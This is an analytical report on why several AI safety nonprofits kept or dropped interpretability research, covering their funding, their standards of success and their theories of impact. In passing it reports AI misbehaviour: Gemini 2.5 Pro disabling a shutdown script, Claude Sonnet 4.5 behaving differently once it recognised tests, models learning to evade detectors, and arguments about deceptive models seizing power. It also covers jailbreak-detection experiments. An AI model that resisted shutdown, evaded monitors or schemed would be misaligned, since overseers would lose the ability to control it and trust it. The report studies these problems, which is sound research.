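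Open Philanthropy's restricted grants also tended to follow individual researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) describes a grant of $1,095,017 over two years for work by David Bau, a professor there. Atticus Geiger's group received $737,000 over two years, according to the funder's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*.

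Open Philanthropy's two grants to FAR.AI were tied to Alex Tamkin, whom the funder was also supporting through a fellowship. The first, in December 2022, was $50,000 for interpretability research, and the second was $100,000 for Tamkin's attempt to design a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. Together they equal about half of 1 per cent of FAR.AI's 2025 commitments, so they gave FAR.AI little reason to keep an interpretability programme once the projects ended. EleutherAI's larger grant might not keep its programme going either if Belrose left.

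A grant that names a focus can still leave the recipient free to work on other things. Apollo's first grant paid the start-up costs of an organisation that also planned to work on evaluations and governance, and its second was for general support, so Apollo could drop interpretability and still serve the purpose of both grants.

Transluce has at least as much freedom to leave interpretability. In 2025, 32 per cent of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce also refuses money from funders who want to forbid an area of research. It still studies model internals, so grant restrictions can't be the reason it stayed.

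### Did insecure funding push anyone out?

Among Redwood, Timaeus and FAR.AI, the organisations with less secure funding tended to stay with interpretability longer, even though slow, uncertain research is an obvious thing to cut when money runs short.

When Shlegeris began to doubt interpretability in December 2022, Redwood was only four months into its 18-month grant. But it never received the $6.6 million that the FTX Future Fund had awarded it. The fund, a charity, had collapsed along with the FTX cryptocurrency exchange that November. Redwood's next grant from Open Philanthropy was also half the size of the previous one. The earlier grants had helped pay for the Constellation office, though, and this time Open Philanthropy listed a separate $3 million for it, so Redwood's research budget may not have fallen by much. Redwood also replaced interpretability with other research, which cost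 money too.

Timaeus's funding was much less secure. In mid-2024 it had 6.5 full-time-equivalent staff and enough money to last until the end of the year. It had raised about $800,000 since October 2023. It asked donors on Manifund for another $670,000 to pay for eight months of work and received $80,680, or 12 per cent. It dropped some planned projects but kept the research programme.

Timaeus received larger grants in 2025. Manifund says Coefficient Giving made two that year, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller one is probably the $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy described as two grants for operating expenses, which Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* dates to January. By then, Timaeus had been working on interpretability for over a year without knowing whether a large funder would support it.

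Timaeus may have stayed with interpretability partly because its researchers' main advantage was their knowledge of singular learning theory. If they had switched to evaluations, they would have been competing with people who knew more about the subject. A small group like this may be more likely to close than to change subject when its money runs out, and a comparison of surviving organisations would leave out the groups that closed.

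Money helps explain why Timaeus gave up its independence. Resolution's founders wanted to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if their approach worked. Automating research is expensive, and they thought one large organisation could raise the money more easily than several small ones.

Resolution says Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant can support several kinds of alignment research, so Resolution could reduce its interpretability work without having to return any of the money.

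A shortage of money is most plausible in the case of Apollo Research. In December 2024, Apollo had nine months' runway, above its minimum of six, but fundraising was taking its leaders away from technical work and management. They wanted long-term donors who would give at least $1 million repeatedly, and a large funder for the interpretability centre they hoped to build.

Apollo's later announcements mention no such funder, and its interpretability programme ended within about a year. Apollo may have had enough money overall but not enough for the larger interpretability team it wanted. Its leaders haven't given this as the reason for ending the programme, though, and a good job offer would explain Sharkey's move to Goodfire at least as well as a shortage of money would.

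### Work that customers would pay for

Apollo also had customers for other work, and was already earning money from governments and AI companies in 2024. When it announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, which it thought it would struggle to meet as a nonprofit.

The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and several others. Apollo was raising the money for its monitoring product, and said investors had offered more than it was raising. Donors would still fund some of its governance work and research, so Apollo could become a company and still do some work that customers wouldn't buy.

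Demand for evaluations may have drawn Apollo away from interpretability, but the timing makes this uncertain. Apollo already had commercial income in December 2024, when it was planning to expand its interpretability team. It had said publicly since 2023, when interpretability was one of its main interests, that it might become a company. Customer demand may have mattered more after Sharkey left, because Apollo could grow its other work instead of rebuilding the team.

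Investors will also fund interpretability, as Goodfire's $150 million round shows. Apollo could have tried to build a business around its own methods. But parameter decomposition had worked only on toy networks when Apollo published it, whereas companies could immediately use a tool to monitor their coding agents.

Customer demand doesn't explain Redwood's exit from interpretability well. In early 2023 Redwood relied on grants, and it moved into AI control, a field it was still inventing and for which it probably had few buyers.

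Transluce will be a useful test because it wants to increase its commercial income. In late 2025, it earned about 20 per cent of its funding and hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. It received no money directly from AI developers that year, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations, so its income must have come from other work. It has named the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, as a client.

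Donations from the public are unlikely to remove Transluce's need for customers. Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of its $11 million target through Manifund, but Steinhardt's Manifund page shows five donations worth $40,250, about 2 per cent of the $2 million. Its most popular tool, Docent, is used to study behaviour. If sales of Docent grow faster than donations, Transluce will have more reason to hire people to study transcripts than to study activations.

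Regulators can have a similar effect even when a charity pays. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to help a group working with the EU AI Office by developing tests of whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI had previously shown that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI reported this, Google cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Few interpretability researchers can show a donor such a direct effect on a company's product.

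### What money was available in 2025 and 2026?

By 2026, money for AI safety in general was much less scarce. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical research, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed more that August than in all of 2025. It now describes its staff's time as the main limit on its work.

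These totals cover much more than interpretability. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* also records a $40 million call for technical AI safety proposals in 2025, which wasn't only for interpretability. A group could get money from Coefficient Giving for understanding neural networks, but it competed with groups that had other ideas about how to make AI safe.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered money specifically for interpretability in a call that closed on 26 May 2026. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. Individual researchers, universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organisations from any country could apply. EleutherAI and Transluce were therefore eligible, but Goodfire apparently wasn't, because the list didn't include companies.

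No more than 10 per cent could go on indirect costs, such as administration, which is tight for a small nonprofit. In its 2024 budget, Timaeus set aside nearly 13 per cent for its fiscal sponsor's charges and a reserve.

Schmidt Sciences required applicants to work on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models or on steering models away from it. It particularly wanted methods that outperform baselines that have no access to a model's parameters. Redwood had spent the first half of 2023 looking for something close to this. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed evidence that ordinary training consistently works better than steering methods inspired by interpretability.

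The call ruled out research on better sparse autoencoders unless applicants also tested whether the autoencoders helped with monitoring or steering. Work on predicting how models will generalise had to show a similar connection to deception. Apollo's parameter decomposition of toy networks and most of Timaeus's work on stages of training would therefore have been poor fits. Apollo's deception probes would have fit well, as would the lie detectors that FAR.AI still studies. So a donor can count work as interpretability even if it isn't an interpretability programme under the rule for sorting the six organisations.

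Some of the excluded research had a better chance of funding in a second Schmidt Sciences call, which closed nine days earlier. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* says one of the call's aims was to explain and forecast why models learn goals that fail in new situations, which is much closer to Timaeus's interests.

Schmidt Sciences is also running a competition for academics and nonprofits, which it describes in *AI Interpretability*. One set of teams has to use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour in language models without knowing in advance what the behaviour is. This is a stricter test than many published demonstrations, in which the same researchers choose both the behaviour and the method for finding it.

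Governments offered money too, but mostly for alignment as a whole. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for researchers around the world. It later added £12 million and announced the first 60 grants. The institute also paid for Timaeus's research on how far models can be compressed.

None of these programmes existed when Redwood left interpretability in 2023. The Schmidt Sciences call might have helped Apollo, but it closed 17 months after Apollo looked for a large funder. A single grant of up to $1 million was also much less than Apollo wanted. FAR.AI had the best opportunity to use the new money, since it was planning to grow its research team from 15 people to at least 30. It still dropped interpretability as a separate agenda.

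## Did they set different standards for a good explanation?

FAR.AI dropped interpretability when it had plenty of money, so its reasons probably had more to do with research than with funding. The same may be true of the other groups. A group that tries to explain nearly everything a trained model does will repeatedly fall short of its goal, while a group that looks for stages in training can succeed without fully explaining any model. If this difference affected who stayed, the groups with the strictest standards should have been the most likely to quit interpretability.

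### What each group counted as success

The groups studied different things and judged their work by different measures. Only Redwood has said whether a simple baseline could have ended its programme, so for the others the last column relies on how each group reacted to simple methods and what its research was for.

| Group | Object of study | Measure of success | Could a simple baseline end the programme? |
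|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, 2022 | Finished models | Share of a model's performance that an explanation recovers | No |
| Redwood, 2023 | Internals of finished models | Solving a safety problem better than black-box methods | Yes, and baselines helped to end it |
| Apollo, 2024 | Parameters and activations of finished models | Shortest description of a network's mechanisms; for probes, detecting deception | Only the work on probes |
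| Timaeus | The training process | Detecting, and later steering, changes in structure | Only if a simpler measure revealed the same changes |
| EleutherAI | Training and finished models | Predicting a model's properties, then controlling them | No: it kept using the tuned lens after a baseline did as well |
| Transluce | Behaviour and internals, which AI tools interpret | Helping a person predict what a model will do | Partly: studying behaviour alone might be enough |
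| FAR.AI | Finished models and their training data | Predicting the effect of an intervention; finding harmful data | Partly: a simple probe often matched its more complicated method |

Redwood's second standard was the harshest, because a method that worked could still fail it if it was unnecessary. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the 2023 debate in which Greenblatt took part, suggests a gentler version, an "industrial policy" that would support promising interpretability methods before they were competitive, as long as somebody eventually compared them with the alternatives.

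Transluce's standard is demanding, but people can check whether an explanation meets it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a post that accompanied Transluce's concept decoder paper, proposes training an AI assistant on tasks such as predicting what will happen if someone changes a model's activations. The assistant would need to understand the model completely to do this perfectly, but people would judge it by answers they could check. The post describes sparse features as valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they are the units the network uses. Bushnaq's main complaint about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) therefore wouldn't rule out Transluce's approach.

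### Were the strictest groups likelier to quit?

Redwood fits the idea of different standards well. In their conversation, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe a strong dislike of changing a goal after failing to meet it. They had wanted to predict when a small model would choose "is" over "was", and when they couldn't, they didn't settle for an easier result. Greenblatt thinks much of the field did. He recalls an early account of how Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, hoped that whole models could be decoded into understandable code, and he wonders whether researchers have since given up on this without saying so.

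They also suspect that nobody can meet the strict standard. Biologists can explain much of what happens in a cell in terms of proteins, because the parts of a protein interact far more with each other than with anything else. Shlegeris doubts that a network's activations form groups like this. If they don't, any description simpler than the network's arithmetic may leave out a lot, and better techniques wouldn't have raised Redwood's scores by much.

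Apollo Research's standard was at least as strict, but it doesn't explain why the programme ended. Apollo wanted to split a network into a minimal set of simple parts that gave "the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses". When existing methods fell short, its researchers built a new one instead of giving up.

The organisation stopped, but the people who had set its standard kept trying to meet it after they left. Sharkey had moved to Goodfire by June 2025, when he appeared in Filan's podcast episode *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). A GreaterWrong post about a second, more scalable version of the method is dated the end of that month, and one about a third version is dated May 2026.

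FAR.AI also doesn't fit the idea that strict standards make groups quit. Its researchers were content with a partial explanation of the Sokoban network, yet it still dropped interpretability. The Alignment Research Center is still working on interpretability, even though its plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation. Of the three groups that left, only Redwood clearly fits the idea.

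### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had a large company's resources but ran into much the same problem as the nonprofits. It spent most of 2024 on SAEs, and for the first half of the year it tried to make them reconstruct a model's activations more accurately using fewer features. Nanda says he didn't learn much from this, because nobody knew what they could do with a better score.

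The team then ran a jailbreak experiment, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAEs with ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction to list synonyms for its key words.

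They expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, whereas a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to go wrong.

The ordinary probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999 out of 1. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, since a probe trained on their reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

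The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from the correction.

Harmful intent is only one concept, and it may be too vague to match a few features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and basketball players' names. They imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new examples. If SAEs are useful, adding an SAE probe to the researcher's options should improve the final results.

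The SAE probe did best on the validation set for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance on new examples. It also didn't help on average when training data were scarce or one of the two classes was rare. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find flaws in datasets without using an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

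Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the confirmation isn't fully independent. But Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also found ordinary probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception. Apollo's leaders therefore had their own evidence against the standard method, as well as the theoretical objections that led them to parameter decomposition.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs need to learn meaningful features to do well on the usual tests. They fixed part of an SAE at random values, or kept it close to them, and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how easy their features were to describe, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit what a model knew.

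One of the baselines was only partly random. Each feature's direction could move until its similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8, which is enough movement to pick up a lot of information. Still, if the usual tests barely distinguish this baseline from normal training, a good score on them isn't strong evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. EleutherAI's experiments with random seeds gave another reason to doubt that SAEs find those features.

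Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, even though the SAEs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, and it recovered almost all the features when every feature was equally common. The failure depends partly on the design, so a better SAE might avoid some of it.

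These results are bad for SAEs but not for looking inside models in general, because the ordinary probes that beat SAEs also use activations. In most of the comparisons, the task also favoured probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Nanda says SAEs are still good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

### How Google DeepMind changed its goal

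After these experiments, the team gave SAEs a lower priority. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin summarised the change in Nanda's view of mechanistic interpretability as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering.

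The team now starts with a safety problem that it expects future models to have and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first and develops a new one only if they fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that passes an objective test.

In its main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers measured the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the tests to make it less likely to recognise that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs had done no better than this simple method. Subtracting the difference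 could in principle have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it, though Google DeepMind doesn't think it did.

In another case, the team explained a model's behaviour without needing to examine its internals. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied.

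One commenter objected that this approach would have ruled out the most important science, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be used, let alone promised results within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer that kind of work. It also wants results soon because it takes seriously the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five years.

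Google DeepMind names Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Steinhardt among the people who had made similar arguments earlier. Its change of goal resembles Redwood's in 2023, and both changes followed doubts about the work. Redwood's leaders had already lost confidence in their explanations, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had spent months improving a score it couldn't interpret. Demanding useful results probably made it easier for both groups to drop reverse-engineering, but they made that demand partly because they had already lost faith in the method.

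### The same work under different names

Google DeepMind's team said that its new approach wasn't really mechanistic interpretability and that it didn't much care about the team's name. To describe its current work, the team drew a grid that sorts projects by whether they use a model's internals and whether they try to explain the model. The nonprofits' work also fits on this grid.

| | Tries to explain the model | Has another aim, such as monitoring |
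|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | EleutherAI's work on SAE features, Timaeus's spectroscopy | Apollo's deception probes, FAR.AI's training with lie detectors |
| Uses only behaviour | Transluce's Docent | Redwood's AI control |

The team used to work only on projects that involved both model internals and explanation. It now also works on projects that involve only one of the two.

Whether an organization stayed or left therefore depends partly on how we label it. Google DeepMind counts as having stayed with interpretability under the rule for sorting the six nonprofits, because it still had a named team that published research. Redwood counts as having left, although it had adopted much the same standard almost three years earlier.

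Whether a group counts as having left depends most on the label in FAR.AI's case. Its lie detector research would fit easily within Google DeepMind's broader programme, and FAR.AI might still count as having stayed if it called this work "pragmatic interpretability". Redwood's exit was a larger change, because most AI control research doesn't require access to a model's internals. Apollo's was also larger, since its plans for 2026 include neither an interpretability team nor the deception probes.

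### The case for trying to explain everything

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but the programmer learns only a little from each value and may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works should help people predict when it will stop working, which matters because future AI systems may be very different from today's.

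Gao also argues that ambitious research has clear ways to measure progress, including causal scrubbing. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Redwood's leaders took low scores as a reason to leave, but Gao takes them as evidence that the field has demanding tests and plenty of room to improve.

Gao's team had found much simpler circuits by training language models in which most of the connection weights were zero. The circuit Redwood found for identifying the recipient of an action had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it had built these models to be easy to understand, and randomly chosen parts of them were much harder to interpret than the parts in the circuits.

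One commenter doubted that the goal made sense because a modern AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could change the answer. The commenter asked how the work would differ from pragmatic interpretability if researchers settled for answers that were more reliable but not certain.

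Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods may stop working when developers rely on them too heavily. If a company uses a detector to train a model, the model may learn to evade the detector, as happened in some of FAR.AI's experiments. A deeper understanding of the model might let the company find and fix the cause of the unwanted behaviour instead.

In the most relevant result from 2026, the former Apollo researchers applied parameter decomposition to a whole language model for the first time (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). The model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its parameters into simple pieces and trained a second system to estimate which pieces the model needed for each token. During training, an adversarial program tested whether the model could do without the other pieces by searching for the most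 damaging combination to remove.

The model ended up with about 10,000 active pieces and needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When the researchers kept only the needed pieces, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they decided which pieces were needed. The original model had reached losses in that range after only 8 to 12 per cent of its training. When they instead removed random amounts of the unneeded pieces, the loss matched the original model's at 27 per cent of its training. Greenblatt had warned that a small difference in loss could account for most of what makes a model capable, and measuring the difference in training compute shows how much was still missing.

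The adversary also exposed a weakness in the decomposition, which failed when the search ran longer. After 20 steps, the combination the adversary found changed the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the change was 25, and the predictions had little to do with the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to withstand every possible attack, though.

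The method avoided one problem with SAEs and transcoders, which tend to split broad features into narrower ones as they get larger. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The method also reproduced the model's predictions more accurately than transcoders did with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective.

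They then used what they had learned to edit the model's parameters by hand and change how it predicted emotions. Apollo's researchers had wanted an explanation detailed enough to allow such precise edits. For a developer who only wants the new behaviour, the obvious baseline is training the model on a few more examples.

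## Did they expect different people to use the results?

The organisations had quite different users in mind. Editing a model's parameters by hand is worth the trouble only if someone needs the extra precision, and a group's theory of impact should make clear who does. Such a theory describes how researchers' findings lead a user to make a different decision, which in turn makes AI less dangerous.

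| Group | Finding | User | Changed decision | How the risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, from 2023 | Safeguards that work even on a hostile model | AI companies | How to restrict and monitor a model | A hostile model has fewer chances to do damage |
| Apollo, 2023 | Evidence that a model is deceptive | AI companies and regulators | Whether to keep training a model or release it | Companies catch deceptive models and try again |
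| Timaeus | How training shapes a model's internal structure | People who train models | What data to use and when to intervene | Dangerous goals are less likely to form |
| Transluce | Public tools for finding and explaining bad behaviour | Independent evaluators, companies and governments | What to fix before release | Fewer problems reach the public |
| EleutherAI | Open models, data and methods | Other researchers | What to study next | It depends on what those researchers find |

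### The weakest step in each plan

Redwood worked backwards from a safety plan. Shlegeris had given talks for years on what an AI company should do if it had to make powerful models safe immediately. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt tell it, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, brought up the same question for the last 20 minutes of a meeting in 2023, and answering it became Greenblatt's main job for months. Almost every promising method they could clearly describe involved preventing a model from doing something, detecting it if it did, or using checks and balances.

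Companies could use these methods soon. Redwood tested them on existing models, and the first paper took two or three people about four months. The least certain step is a company's decision to use them, because Redwood assumed the developer would accept slower progress or a somewhat worse product in return for safety.

At its launch, Apollo planned a larger role for interpretability. Its founders expected capable models to learn to fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually need some access to models' internals. Good tests for deception would also let developers try again after a failure, instead of having to make a powerful model safe at the first attempt. But interpretability didn't yet work well enough on the most advanced models, so Apollo split its research in two and hoped to combine the halves later.

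The interpretability half therefore depended on a method that didn't exist yet and on companies agreeing to share model internals, while the behavioural half could start without either. Apollo said in 2023 that its interpretability researchers wanted to "fail fast", so that they could either commit more to the work or drop it. Apollo ended the programme two years later, which is consistent with this, though it hasn't given that as the reason.

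Timaeus's research has to go through the most steps before a company uses it. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. On this view, developers need a theory of how training shapes a model before they can make it reliably safe. The theory has to hold for the largest models, somebody has to turn it into a training method, and a company has to adopt the method. The last step may be the least likely to happen, since Resolution itself says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train the largest models.

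Transluce thinks it would most likely fail by building good tools that people use but that don't fundamentally change how anyone understands AI, or by improving oversight more slowly than AI improves. The behavioural tools are already in use, but it is uncertain whether their users make better decisions.

EleutherAI gives the least complete account of how its results would lead to safer AI. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* describes the organisation as well placed to support interpretability research on larger models that resemble commercial ones. This clearly helps researchers, who can benefit as soon as EleutherAI releases something. But the safety benefit depends on somebody else having a good theory of impact, and EleutherAI gives no date by which that should happen.

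### Critics of these plans

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) criticised most chains of this kind in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which appeared three months after Apollo launched and two months before Timaeus did. He started from a list of 20 theories of impact that Nanda had compiled. He thought people would probably do better without interpretability for almost any practical goal, and he suspected this was why Redwood had stopped working on it. Redwood's leaders largely confirmed this more than two years later, when Greenblatt recalled that there was very often an easier way.

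One of Nanda's theories was that interpretability would help people predict what future AI systems will do. Segerie objected that researchers mostly used it to explain things someone had already discovered another way. For instance, they could measure a model's loss and ask it to copy random text to see that it had suddenly learned to continue repeated patterns. They used induction heads to explain the change afterwards.

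Segerie asked whether there were any counterexamples, and there are now at least two. Simplex's researchers predicted the shape of a transformer's belief states before looking for it, and Elliott and colleagues expected, before training their simulated mouse, that it would learn in jumps. Both were toy systems, so they don't show that anyone can make such predictions about a commercial model.

Segerie's most serious objection was about deception, which many people hoped interpretability would detect. He quoted an argument by Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. A factory cleaning robot doesn't need to plan for ending up in a jungle. Similarly, a model might behave well because doing so is a good general strategy for gaining influence, and start planning to seize power only when it gets the chance.

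This is a problem for Apollo's plan, in which evaluators look for deception in a finished model. It is less of a problem for Timaeus, which had Hubinger as an adviser when it launched. A developer who could choose a model's goals during training wouldn't have to catch the model thinking deceptively.

Segerie also doubted that a complete list of a model's features would show whether it was safe, because knowing what each feature responds to doesn't reveal what the features will do together. If a feature responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising dangerous objects.

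About a year and a half later, Segerie reviewed the post and withdrew some of these claims. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked better than he expected, and he no longer thought interpretability was likely to do harm by helping companies build more powerful AI. He also thought he had undervalued scientific understanding for its own sake. He had called detecting deception with interpretability "out of reach", but now claimed only that detecting it without interpretability was much simpler.

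Segerie was unsure whether his main claim would remain true, but he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. In the same review, he mentioned a possible exception from a group called Sieve, which reported that SAEs let it control a model's output on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, a length at which models often failed to follow written instructions. He called this interesting, but possibly still a toy example.

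Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more general criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. A leading model takes up terabytes, and if anyone could explain it in a paragraph, its developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

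They support this with many disappointing results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

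The point about length is weaker than it looks, because serious supporters of reverse-engineering don't need an explanation that fits in a paragraph. In a comment on Segerie's post, Greenblatt estimated that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. No person could use an explanation that long directly, but an AI assistant might be able to answer questions about it, much as Transluce hopes one can for activations.

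Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering as an alternative, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge. Because representation engineering also uses model internals, their criticism applies to the reverse-engineering that Redwood and Apollo attempted, but hardly at all to FAR.AI's lie detectors or Transluce's concept decoders.

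### How much could a perfect explanation prove?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, includes a good example of Redwood's easier route. One participant imagined asking a model an innocent question and seeing its neurons for murder and deception activate. This wouldn't catch every deceptive model, but it would be an obvious warning. Another replied that training a probe to recognise murder and deception, then watching for it to respond at suspicious times, would be more effective. A third agreed that this was the first thing to try, but would trust an SAE feature somewhat more if researchers could find one.

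The sceptics also argued that a full explanation of a model might not rule out scheming. Even if researchers turned the model into a huge program in which every line made sense, the lines might interact in ways nobody foresaw. The sceptics therefore doubted that interpretability would ever provide enough evidence to lower the estimated odds of scheming more than tenfold.

If a company starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is scheming, the odds are 1 to 4. Evidence of that strength would lower them to 1 to 40, or about 2.4 per cent. That would be a great improvement, but the company might still not want to give the model control of anything important.

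Proving that a model is deceptive could be much easier than proving that it isn't. Researchers who understood a model well might be able to construct a situation in which it tried to take over, and one clear example would be enough. But other methods can also find such examples, so interpretability would again have to compete with them.

Testing whether interpretability can find a scheming model is also hard, because researchers have no natural examples in which they already know whether the model is scheming. They can train a model to scheme, but if they use only simple training methods, that model may be easier to catch than a real schemer. If they may use any method, they can make the model good at defeating the particular tool being tested, which a real schemer might not be.

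### Replies to the critics

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought Segerie was asking the wrong question. He replied that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. A critic of Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach later made a similar argument about Newton and Darwin. Ngo thought interpretability was the best way to gain a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to do it.

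History contains many discoveries like this, but the argument would also support almost any basic research. It can't show how many people should work on interpretability, and Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it. It also works better for some groups than others. Timaeus and EleutherAI can reasonably say that they are doing science whose uses will become clear later. Apollo had promised tests for deception, so its interpretability work needed to become useful to evaluators.

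The sceptics in the debate with Nanda also thought a research programme could do without a full theory of impact, as long as it had a way to show steady improvement at some task or a clear argument that it would eventually be useful. Transluce can show improvement by checking its assistants' answers, and Timaeus has an argument for eventual usefulness. EleutherAI's argument for eventual usefulness is weaker, but other researchers' use of Pythia is evidence that its work has some value.

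Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a more practical reply, that interpretability could create new abilities that improve other safety methods. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. With tools for reading activations, each could criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated argument. Shah admitted it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination.

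Shah also noticed that some of Segerie's objections applied well beyond interpretability. Segerie warned that a model might learn to fool interpretability tools if developers trained against them. But this could happen with any method of training a model to be safe, so it isn't a reason to prefer the alternatives.

Some people think it is a mistake to compare interpretability with simpler methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers keep only the work that beats a black-box baseline, they will end up with methods that score well but don't necessarily help them understand models. This is a fair warning to a group that wants to understand models, but a regulator who has to decide whether a model is safe has less reason to care how the answer was obtained.

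That difference between users helps explain which nonprofits left interpretability. Redwood and Apollo wanted to help people make decisions about particular models, and those people could use any method that worked. EleutherAI and Decode serve researchers who want to understand networks, and behavioural tests can't replace that understanding. Transluce serves evaluators and has moved towards studying behaviour, as we would expect. FAR.AI fits this explanation less well because its Sokoban study was basic science, and Timaeus ultimately needs AI companies to use its results, though most of its current users are researchers.

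### Has interpretability changed a decision?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Potts, a strong supporter of the field, couldn't point to a success in safety. Potts credits interpretability with several improvements to AI models, including better image classifiers, but attributes most gains in safety to behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design.

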